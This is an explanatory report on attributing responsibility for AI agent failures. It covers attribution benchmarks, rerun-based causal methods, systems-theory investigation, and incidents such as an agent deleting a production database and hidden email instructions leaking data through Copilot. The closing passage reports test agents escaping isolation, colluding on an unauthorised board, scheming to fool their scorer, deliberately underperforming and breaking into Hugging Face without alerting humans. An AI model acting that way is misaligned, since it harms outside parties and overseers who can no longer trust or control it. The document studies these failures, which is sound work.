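Both definitions depend on a judgment about what each agent's job was, even though only one of them mentions roles. Read literally, the 2025 definition tends to move the label towards the start of the log. The orchestrator could have told the researcher at step 1 to attach a source to every figure, and that might have saved the briefing too. To keep the label at step 3, somebody has to decide that the orchestrator's instruction was good enough not to count as a mistake. Chen and colleagues' formula tends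 to move the label towards the end. After the verifier approved the draft, whichever agent delivered it could still have looked up the figure, so failure was not strictly inevitable until the last step. To prevent this, they add a rule that a chance of recovery counts only if some agent was explicitly responsible for taking it.

So the "ground truth" in these datasets includes a decision about whose duty it was to get the fact right and who was entitled to rely on someone else. That decision may be sensible, but it is the same kind that Du and Chen asked investigators to register in advance, and here it is part of a label that looks like a measurement.

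Chen and colleagues' rule suits a developer who wants to know why the checks failed to catch an error. It is less suitable for judging conduct, because adding a useless verifier to the team would clear the researcher of blame even if the researcher did exactly the same thing. The 2025 rule has the opposite problem, since a verifier that approves everything is not blamed for missing an earlier agent's error. It often makes sense for a developer to fix both agents, but a label that names only one leaves out the other.

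The choice also affects how well a judge appears to perform. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that several methods often wrongly blamed the verification agent in Who&When's automatic systems. They explain that earlier mistakes first become visible at verification, so the judge takes a symptom for the cause. That is probably true in many cases, but if the verifier had a duty to catch the mistake, blaming it would count as wrong on Who&When and right on TraceElephant.

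Xia and colleagues also describe a real case from Who&When that is harder than the invented one. A user asked how much money someone could earn by collecting bottles, with Wikipedia as the source. A recycling expert agent failed for several steps to find the price per bottle. A validation expert agent then assumed a price. It later said the team should recheck Wikipedia, but the run ended with an answer based on the assumed price. The label places the error with the validation expert, at the step where it assumed the price. That seems fair, but it treats the recycling expert's failure to find the price as bad luck rather than an error, and it leaves out whatever allowed the run to end without the recheck.

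### How far do experts agree?

Competent people sometimes disagree about the labels, as we would expect if the labels contain judgements of this kind. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts independently read 289 logs and flag every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps flagged by at least one expert, only 16.2% were flagged by all three, and 56.1% were flagged by just one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might find it acceptable to start by writing code.

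These figures probably overstate the problem, because an expert who flags every slip will disagree with one who flags only the serious ones. Agreement is higher when annotators have to choose a single error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators find the critical error in each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed in 98.2% of the runs from one source and 91.9% of those from the other, a set of long coding tasks. Chen and colleagues' annotators, working separately, reached an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are respectable, but in a fair number of cases the official answer still depended on the discussion afterwards.

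In and colleagues conclude that models are better at attribution than early results suggested, and they blame benchmarks that accept only one answer. They had each model read a log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and compared this ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking. The claim is convincing for short logs. On long logs, a ranking that scores 0.44 can suggest where to start reading, but an investigator would still have to read those steps.

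### A counterfactual that nobody runs

The definition of a decisive error refers to a second run in which somebody has corrected the mistake, but most judges never see such a run. Xia and colleagues state that their judge only approximates the correction by reasoning over the log, without carrying it out, and Liao and colleagues describe their final check in similar terms. A sceptic can fairly object that such a judge is guessing how the corrected run would have gone.

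The objection also applies to the labels, because Who&When's experts relied on judgement, as Liao and colleagues point out in defence of their own method. A high score on that dataset therefore means that a model's guesses match those of a few careful people, who may have been wrong.

Guesses of this kind can still be useful. In the PocketOS incident, it is clear without a rerun that the volume would have survived at that point if the agent had not sent the command. Guessing becomes harder as more steps separate the mistake from the result, because the effect of a better instruction at step 2 depends on what every agent would have done with it afterwards. TraceElephant's results fit this. In failures of the hand-built system, judges found the right step in 52% of cases when it was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 8% when it was in the first third. By this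 measure, judges are worst at finding early planning errors, which developers would most like to catch.

One remedy is to insert the error on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to the original dataset, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its builders replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject an error there, and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep a run only if the error turned success into failure. Success without the error and failure with it have therefore each been observed at least once for these runs. *AgenTracer* also gets its labels from injected errors and replays. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some *Who&When Pro* runs still have several acceptable answers.

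Artificial errors are too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. In the two systems of Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning, it found 95% and 100% of the injected errors. In the second system, GPT-4.1 found 58.8% after reading the whole log. In one of these errors, an agent announced that a book was ready to put away, although an earlier step showed that the agent had not found it. A person would need both steps to see the mistake, but the classifier detected it from one, so it must have been responding to how injected errors are worded. Judges trained on such labels pick up similar clues.

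On another benchmark, AFTraj, the word-counting classifier did worse than GPT-4.1 on natural failures, although both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, so the tie depended on the benchmark's mix of the two. Xu and Gao caution that the two groups also differ in subject, since all the coding failures were injected. Even so, a developer choosing a judge for real incidents should look at its score on natural failures. *RecordRoute* (2026) already separates the two groups and tests how well it locates errors only on natural failures.

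Chen and colleagues tried the other remedy, running the correction. Their judge proposes up to three suspect steps, and a program restarts the system, steers the agent away from the supposed mistake and monitors the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They did not let the runs finish because they had found that many failures come from the system's design, so correcting one step may not make the task succeed. If so, some of these runs contain no decisive error in the 2025 sense, although the annotators still had to name a step.

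### What a label cannot name

Every label in Who&When and TraceElephant consists of an agent (or a working part of one) and a step. If something else caused the failure, the annotators must either blame an agent or leave the run out. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs of agents using software tools and removed 12 because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. That was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but those 12 cases are where an investigator would most need to look beyond the agent.

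Annotators can also handle such cases by blaming the agent, which is harder to detect. In TraceElephant, about half of the labels are for agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise deal with the outside world. Chen and colleagues suggest that these agents fail often because websites, files and other programs are unpredictable. Some of those failures might equally be blamed on a badly designed tool or a misleading error message, but there is no label for the person who wrote the tool or the message.

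These runs involve no human operators. The tasks come from public test sets, so nobody has left a password in a file, granted too much access or ignored a warning, and a failure is a wrong answer or faulty code that affects no customers. TraceElephant records how each system was set up, which gives a judge some evidence about design, but its labels still have to name one of the system's own components.

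In the PocketOS case, a perfect judge of this kind would probably name the Cursor agent and the step where it decided to delete the volume, which is factor A in the small model. The judge could not name T1 or T2, because both tokens were in place before the log began. It also could not name the absence of the 48-hour delay that Railway added a week later, because the missing delay was not a step that any agent took.

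## Attribution when the agent might act differently on a second run

A developer who doubts a judge's reading of a log can correct the suspect step, restart the agent there and check whether the outcome changes. One restart is weak evidence, because the agent may act differently for reasons unrelated to the correction. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of web-browsing agents three times each, with the same settings. At least one repeat failed in 39 of the 54 cases, and slightly more than half of all the repeats failed. If someone had edited a prompt before the repeats, people would probably have blamed the edit for the failures.

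### Why the same input gives different outputs

Luan and colleagues had even set the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable one. The same input should then always give the same text, but on hosted models it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

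Computers store numbers with limited precision and round at each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds the numbers for each request. An agent's next step can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

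The effect matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company used code that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, such code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the processors also affect the output, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

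Agents also depend on outside conditions that can change between runs. One of Luan and colleagues' agents received a normal response from Wikipedia in the original run but a "too many requests" error in the replay.

An agent might act differently on a second run, so the answer to "what would have happened otherwise?" is the percentage of runs that would have ended in harm, rather than a single outcome.

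### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool built around such distributions. It treats a run as a structural causal model in which the agent's choice at each step is a random draw. The investigator changes one thing at one step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and counts the failures. The tool offers five changes:

- draw the agent's action again, with nothing else altered
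- force a particular action
- replace the result that a software tool returned
- edit the instructions or history that the agent had in front of it
- hand the run over to a different model from that step on

The last three changes can point to parties that a judge reading the log has no label for. At PocketOS, an investigator could replace the contents of the file that held the token and see how often the agent still found a way to delete something. Editing the instructions would test how much the wording of the rules against destructive commands mattered. Replacing Anthropic's model with another would test how much the outcome depended on the model. A later section uses the same swap to test fairness.

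The basic measurement is to have the agent choose its action again, which shows how much the outcome depended on that one decision. The tool reports each failure rate with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. These ranges can be wide. For example, one failure in 20 reruns fits a true failure rate of anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

Redrawing one step can mislead because it also redraws every step after it. Suppose an agent first lists the files in a project, which has no effect on the outcome. It then decides whether to delete a volume, and chooses to delete it 5% of the time. Finally, it sends the command it chose. In the run under investigation, it deleted the volume.

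| Reruns start with | Runs that end in deletion | Fall from the observed run |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the files | 5% | 95 points |
| Deciding what to do | 5% | 95 points |
| Sending the command | 100% | None |

Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still rescues the run, meaning the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule correctly picks the decision. Rerunning from the file listing produces a fall about as large, but only because it also gives the agent a fresh chance at the decision.

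The rule is less reliable when an agent sometimes backs out at the last moment. Suppose it refuses to send the command in 2% of reruns. An investigator who does 20 reruns will probably see no refusals and attribute the incident to the decision. One who does 1,000 will see about 20 refusals, find that the interval excludes zero, and attribute the incident to the command. The verdict should not depend on the number of reruns, and the investigator could prevent this by ignoring effects below some minimum size. The rule also favours late steps, as Chen and colleagues' definition of the decisive error does. In the market briefing, an investigator using the rule would attribute the incident to the fact-checker that approved the invented figure, if that fact-checker sometimes rejects such figures.

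When a failure requires two bad decisions, the tool estimates Shapley values, treating each step as a player. A group's value is the failure rate when the steps in the group are kept as they were and the agent resamples the rest. The tool averages each step's effect on this rate over randomly chosen orders of the steps. It runs the agent again each time a group comes up, because reusing earlier results would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

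Shah checked both methods on invented models with a planted cause. In a three-step model whose middle step was decisive, the tool identified the middle step. Another model failed only if two steps both went wrong, and the correct total to share out was 0.91. This implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since both then go wrong 9% of the time and 1 − 0.09 is 0.91. Each step should get half, or 0.455. The tool assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step, for a total of 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time over-counts in this model. Starting again from the first faulty step lowers the failure rate by 91 percentage points and starting from the second lowers it by 70, which adds up to 161 points when there are only 91 to share.

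This is a good check of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the rule picks the right step in a real run, where nobody planted the cause. Shah also restricts the tool to simulated software, because a faithful rerun of the PocketOS incident would delete another database. If a language model decides whether each rerun counts as a failure, its mistakes add to the noise.

### Bad luck or bad odds

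Suppose investigators restart the PocketOS agent many times from the moment it met the credential problem. If 95% of the reruns end in deletion, random variation in the agent's choices hardly mattered. Resampling a single step would seldom prevent the deletion, so there may be no single step to identify as the cause. The investigators should look at what the reruns shared, which is the situation, the instructions and the model's general behaviour. If only 5% end in deletion, the same situation was usually harmless, and the deletion depended on which choices the agent happened to make in that run.

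The deletion in the second case was bad luck for that one run, but somebody gave an agent with a 5% chance of doing this access to a production system. An operator who sets it 1,000 such tasks should expect about 50 deletions, and a developer whose model meets the same situation all over the world can hardly blame chance. When the rate is low, the question is less why the agent did it than who accepted the risk and whether they knew about it.

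Failures that might not recur on a second run may become more typical as agents improve. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected failures from agents that handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. They wanted failures that recur, so they restarted each candidate five times and kept it only if the agent recovered at most once. All 62 failures they kept came from three weaker agents. A stronger agent made 210 attempts at similar tasks and produced just three failures that recurred when it tried the task again from the beginning. Even for those three, the agent recovered in 60% to 80% of restarts. One agent in one simulated shop is thin evidence, but it makes sense that developers find and remove the repeatable failures first.

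### The probability of necessity

An investigator who knows how often an agent fails with and without some factor still has to say something about the failure that actually happened. Judea Pearl defined the relevant quantity in 1999. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without factor X, given that X was present and the harm did occur:

PN = P(no harm without X | X and harm both occurred)

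It is the but-for test with a probability attached. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how far failure rates can pin it down. If there is no confounding, which means that the cases with and without X do not differ in some other way that affects the outcome, then

PN ≥ 1 − (failure rate without X) / (failure rate with X)

Suppose a changed prompt raises an agent's rate of deletion from 1% to 5%. Then the probability of necessity (PN), the share of deletions under the new prompt that would not have happened under the old one, is at least 1 − 1/5, or 80%. It is exactly 80% if the new prompt never prevents a deletion that the old one would have produced.

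Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a party responsible when its product more than doubled a risk. The courts were cautious by this formula, since a doubled risk already makes PN at least one half.

In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the model that made the reported mistake least often made it in 18% of runs with the blamed cause present and at most 1% without it. Even for this model, the cause was necessary in at least 94% of the failures.

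A necessary factor can still be far from sufficient. Under the new prompt, 95% of runs do no harm. But most of the deletions required both the new prompt and an unlucky draw by the agent, so the prompt's author can't avoid blame by citing the draw, nor can the developer by citing the prompt.

The condition about confounding is easy to break, and Tian and Pearl give an invented example in which it fails. In an experiment that assigns a drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with it and 14 without it. The formula gives a PN of at least 12.5%. But among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 takers and 28 of 1,000 non-takers die. If none of those 2,000 people had taken the drug, the experimental rate of 14 per 1,000 implies 28 deaths, and the non-takers already account for all 28. So the two takers who died would both have lived without the drug, and PN for them is 100%.

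Something similar could happen with agents if operators used a bold prompt mainly on projects where there was little to break. Production logs would then make the prompt look safer than it is. Reruns avoid this if they all start from the situation in which the incident occurred, because the investigator chooses the prompt for each run. Where some confounding remains, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of what influences what can narrow the range for PN.

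### How many reruns, and compared with what

These formulas use failure rates, and measuring the rate of a rare failure takes many runs. An agent that makes a deletion in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of making none in 20 reruns (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Ruling out a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 reruns without a deletion, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

Comparing two rates takes more. To have an 80% chance of telling 5% from 1% at the usual level of statistical significance, an investigator needs about

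(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.05 − 0.01)² ≈ 280

runs with each prompt. And that only establishes that the prompts differ. A typical result would be 14 deletions against 3, from which the lower limit on PN could be anywhere between about 26% and 94%. A lawyer who tells a court "at least 80%" on the strength of 280 reruns per prompt is overselling them.

More reruns won't help if they start from the wrong state. Luan and colleagues restart the agents' program and feed it the recorded model outputs and tool results up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the record. From there, everything runs live. Replaying up to the faulty step reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for rerunning the whole task. Most cases had only two or three recorded steps to replay, but in those with nine or more, the advantage grew to 26 percentage points.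 A replay can still differ from the original in a consistent way, for instance because a website has changed, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging over more samples can't in general remove such a shift.

Failed runs sometimes succeed when restarted, even without a correction, so corrected runs need a baseline for comparison. Canale and Soulis therefore pair every proposed correction with a placebo, in which they put the agent's original action back at the same step and let the agent continue from there. They score the correction by the difference in success rates. When they restarted their 62 failures at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, compared with only 3.5% when they restarted the same failures from the first irreversible action. Someone testing a useless correction at a random step without a placebo could therefore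 have reported that it worked more than a quarter of the time.

A placebo can also reveal a harmful correction. In one run, a model proposed changing the amount of a refund, and all five continuations with the new amount failed. Three of five succeeded in the placebo, which kept the original amount.

A rerun can succeed without fixing the problem that caused the original failure. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents failed because they could not extract the weather data. A rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, but the agents still had no data, and their output stated that the answer relied on general historical patterns.

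### Holding the dice fixed

Rates describe what tends to happen across many runs. To learn how the prompt affected one particular run, investigators would want to keep that run's random draws the same and change only the prompt. This is possible, at least in theory.

To choose a token, the program can take the logarithm of each token's probability, add a separate random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest total. This Gumbel-max method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. It also separates the model's probabilities from the random numbers, so an investigator can keep the same random numbers and put in new probabilities.

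We can treat the agent's decision as a single draw between deleting, at 5%, and asking the user, at 95%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −3.00 and −0.05. Suppose the random numbers were 3.5 for deleting and 0.3 for asking. Adding them to the logarithms gives 0.50 and 0.25. Deleting has the higher total, so the agent deletes. Under the old prompt, the probabilities were 1% and 99%, with logarithms of −4.61 and −0.01. The same random numbers give totals of −1.11 and 0.29, so the agent would have asked instead of deleting. Had the random number for deleting been 5.5, the agent would have deleted under either prompt.

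Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this into two small open models by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing the starting seed isn't enough, because the draws no longer match the same tokens when the model restarts with a longer input. One model wrote a sad story about a Captain Lyra. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the random numbers, the story began almost identically but ended happily. A trivial edit can therefore reverse an outcome even when the random numbers stay the same, which is a reason to doubt that this method can trace a long run. If nobody saved the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer values that would have produced the observed text.

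Gumbel-max is only one of many mechanisms that fit the same behaviour. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives two mechanisms that produce identical statistics but opposite answers about what would have happened. For example, the agent might draw a number between 0 and 1 and, under the changed prompt, delete if the number is below 0.05.

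- If it deletes under the old prompt when the number is below 0.01, a fifth of the deletions would have happened anyway, and PN is 80%.
- If it deletes under the old prompt when the number is above 0.99, none of them would have, and PN is 100%.
- If it draws a fresh number for each prompt, PN is 99%.

All three agents delete 5% of the time under one prompt and 1% of the time under the other, so we could not tell them apart however many times we reran them. This is why Tian and Pearl's formula gives a lower limit rather than an exact value.

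Gumbel-max yields 80% here because of a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. The outcome can switch to an alternative only if that alternative has become more likely relative to the actual outcome. This seems reasonable, but Oberst and Sontag say that assumptions of this kind "cannot be tested by data". Chatzi and colleagues also cite later work that found the property sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

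A provider that sampled this way and kept the random numbers would know this about its software instead of assuming it. But it would be an odd basis for blame, because another provider could serve the same model with a different sampler. That provider's agents would behave the same in every test, yet the verdict on an identical incident could be the opposite. Reporting the range, 80% to 100%, is more honest.

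### Sharing responsibility for a risk

Another approach divides the probability of harm among the agents. Mu and Najib (2026) do this with Shapley values in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, for settings where several agents act and chance plays a role. A group's value is the probability of harm if its members do what they actually did while everyone else does whatever makes the harm least likely.

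In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If it had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. With both braking, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With only the second braking it would have been 0.6, and with only the first, 0.2. The shares are

- first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
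- second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' shares of the blame add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained with the best possible driving, so it is not included in either car's share. The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If both cars had braked and slid into each other anyway, both shares would have been zero.

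These shares depend on how the agents were disposed to act, not on luck in a particular run. If the agent in the small model of the PocketOS incident decides to delete 5% of the time, its share is two thirds of 0.05, or about 0.033, and each token's share is about 0.008, whether or not the agent deletes the database that day. That makes the shares attractive for judging conduct, since an operator who leaves a token lying around is equally careless either way. But they don't help a car rental firm that has lost its bookings, because it wants compensation for all of the loss, not 5% of it.

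Mu and Najib also assume that each agent's choice depends only on the present state and that the investigator knows every probability. A language-model agent fits the first assumption only if "the present state" includes everything it has read so far. The second assumption raises the problem of the 280 reruns again, for every agent and every combination.

### What each method takes for granted

Of the methods in the earlier sections, only the fault tree included probabilities from the start. Those probabilities describe a kind of incident, so they can't show whether this particular deletion was due to chance. In their basic forms, the but-for test and the Shapley value treat the agent's decision as something that either happens or doesn't. A judge reading a log has only one run to work from and must guess how others would have gone. The judge's answers also vary between runs. When Canale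 and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice, it named the same step in only 74% of them.

| Method | What it assumes about chance | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Removing a factor leads to one definite outcome | Compare failure rates with and without the factor, and give a range for the probability of necessity |
| Shapley value | Each group of factors has one known value | Use each group's probability of harm, estimated from repeated runs, with confidence intervals |
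| Fault tree | Each basic event has a fixed, known probability | Measure the agent's error rate in the situation it actually met, and again if the situation changes |
| Log-reading judge | One run is enough to tell what a correction would have done | Have the judge read the log several times, then rerun its correction beside a placebo |

All four repairs require someone to run the agent again with the same model, the same inputs and a safe copy of the systems it touched. In the PocketOS incident, no single party had all of these. Crane's company had the project files, Cursor had its own instructions to the model and the program that ran the agent's loop, Anthropic had the model, and Railway had the interface that carried out the command.

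## Investigating the whole system, and incidents with many agents

No part of the system malfunctioned when the agent deleted PocketOS's data. The token had the powers that Railway gave such tokens, and Railway's interface carried out the command as it always had. An investigator who looks for the part that failed will find only poor decisions by people and an agent. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that accidents in which no part fails are becoming more important, and that investigators need a different idea of what an accident is.

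Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident happens when the people and machines responsible for a constraint do not enforce it. She takes this view because the traditional model of an accident, a chain of failures in which one part breaks and makes the next one break, suits parts that wear out, such as valves and pumps. Software does not wear out, and when it contributes to an accident, it has usually done exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that was dangerous.

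Her model, STAMP, describes them all as controllers. A controller can be a person, a program or a company's management. It acts on its picture of whatever it controls, which Leveson calls a process model, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. If the feedback is missing or wrong, a controller can cause harm even when it does its job carefully. Crane thought his token was for managing web domains, and he got no feedback to the contrary until the data was gone.

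Leveson's main example is a reactor that exploded in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the exhaust, which also trapped the gas. The operators had raised the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms, so many investigators would have blamed operator error and looked no further.

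But the operators expected alarms during a restart. They had no training in restarting the plant, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed. Nobody had repeated the tests, even though the new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. Leveson puts causes like the failure to repeat the tests at the highest of three levels, above the physical events and the conditions that directly produced them. Correcting these highest-level causes does the most good, because the same weakness can lead to many different accidents.

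### The steps of CAST

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of her handbook, gives five steps:

1. Assemble the basic facts. Define the system, the loss, the hazardous state that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented that state. Describe the events without drawing conclusions or blaming anyone.
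2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what was supposed to control what, and with what feedback.
3. Examine each controller. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the method ask for its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain them and the errors in its picture of the situation.
4. Look for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, economic pressure or changes that nobody reviewed.
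5. Recommend changes, make somebody responsible for each one, and check later whether they worked.

For PocketOS, the constraint might be that no automated command may destroy live data together with every backup the customer can see. The third step would then start something like this:

| Controller | What it could control | Its picture of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Crane's company | The agent's instructions and access | The token was for managing web domains |
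| The agent | The command | Unclear, because the published record leaves out the steps before the command |
| Anthropic | The model's training, and warnings about it | The model sometimes took risky actions without asking |
| Railway | How quickly a deletion took effect | Cooper thought such a deletion should not be possible, while Abdelwahab said the interface had always allowed it |

The fourth step shows that almost everything Crane needed to know was already public, in Railway's documentation and forum and in Anthropic's system card, but none of it reached him when he created the token or relied on the backups. The earlier methods missed this. A but-for test could include "nobody warned him" as a factor, but only if the investigator had already thought of it.

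### When everything contributed

Leveson complains that root-cause analysis stops too early. An investigator who wants a single cause usually settles on the person closest to the accident, and a single cause makes it easy to announce a solution. Hindsight makes that person easier to blame, because what the operator should have done seems obvious once we know the outcome. Her criticism is less fair to a careful fault tree, which can include a common cause such as Railway's default for tokens. But a fault tree does not prompt the analyst to ask why the default was there.

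Leveson admits there are few good comparisons between her methods and older ones. In the one she considers most scientific, two expert teams separately studied part of a fertiliser plant. One used STPA, CAST's counterpart for predicting accidents, and the other used an older method called HAZOP. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement that mattered in a later hydrogen fire. The comparison covered only one plant, and it tested methods for predicting accidents, which is a different task from explaining them.

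CAST also raises the practical worry that no one will act on its findings. If an accident came from the feedback, the culture, the budget and the regulator, each party can agree with the analysis and wait for the others to act. Leveson herself lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes of the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, and an investigation that lists forty contributing factors without naming anyone responsible could diffuse responsibility in the same way.

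CAST's last step is meant to prevent this, and it can work well inside one company, where a manager can give somebody the task and the budget. But nobody had authority over PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic together. Railway added its delay within a week, and no CAST report could have ordered the other three to do anything. CAST also does not try to settle who deserves criticism. In the paper that introduced her model, Leveson wrote that the most effective models go beyond assigning blame. (The next section discusses the case for keeping safety investigations separate from punishment.)

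### What an investigator of agents needs to know

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt methods from aviation and other dangerous industries to AI agents. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the program that surrounds the model.
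- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, and concern the task, the tools and the available information. An unclear request is one example, and more access than the task requires, as at PocketOS, is another.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes, from overlooking a piece of information to carrying out an action badly. The three authors mean visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that agents think like humans.

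Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found and Microsoft repaired. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters did not catch the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs.

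Ezell and colleagues therefore set out which records a developer or deployer should put in an incident report and which it should keep in case investigators ask:

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the log, with private details removed | Every input and output of the model and the surrounding program, including written reasoning, with times |
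| System | The exact version and settings, with links to public documentation | Training details, a history of changes, and secure access to the model for reconstructing the incident |
| Tools | What each tool does and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with it, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

At PocketOS, asking how the agent got access would have led investigators straight to the token. But the records must still exist when somebody asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Under agreements with some customers, it normally kept nothing. If an incident was discovered after two months, the logs might already have been deleted or might never have been kept.

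Their framework is closer to a failure chain than Leveson would like, because they describe a "chain of causes" that runs from system and contextual factors to the agent's error. It also has no obvious category for a manager who learns of a problem and lets the work continue, which mattered a great deal in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still in its early stages. The month it appeared, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's production servers and copied private data and code.

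The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. But they all fetched software from the same internal store. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

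OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances (running copies) of an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent, and nearly all the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

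Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the specified flaw did not let anyone in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its tasks. The agents worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. They wrote that it would read the record of their actions to check that they had used the right flaw, although OpenAI was not running any such check. Most attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scoring program worked.

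The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others deliberately ruined their chances on their own tasks to get information for the rest. Many wrote that the attack was out of bounds, and at least one refused to take part, but such reservations rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

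### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's response, and how training had produced the behaviour were out of scope. The findings therefore provide a lot of evidence about the agents' causal contribution and very little about culpability at OpenAI.

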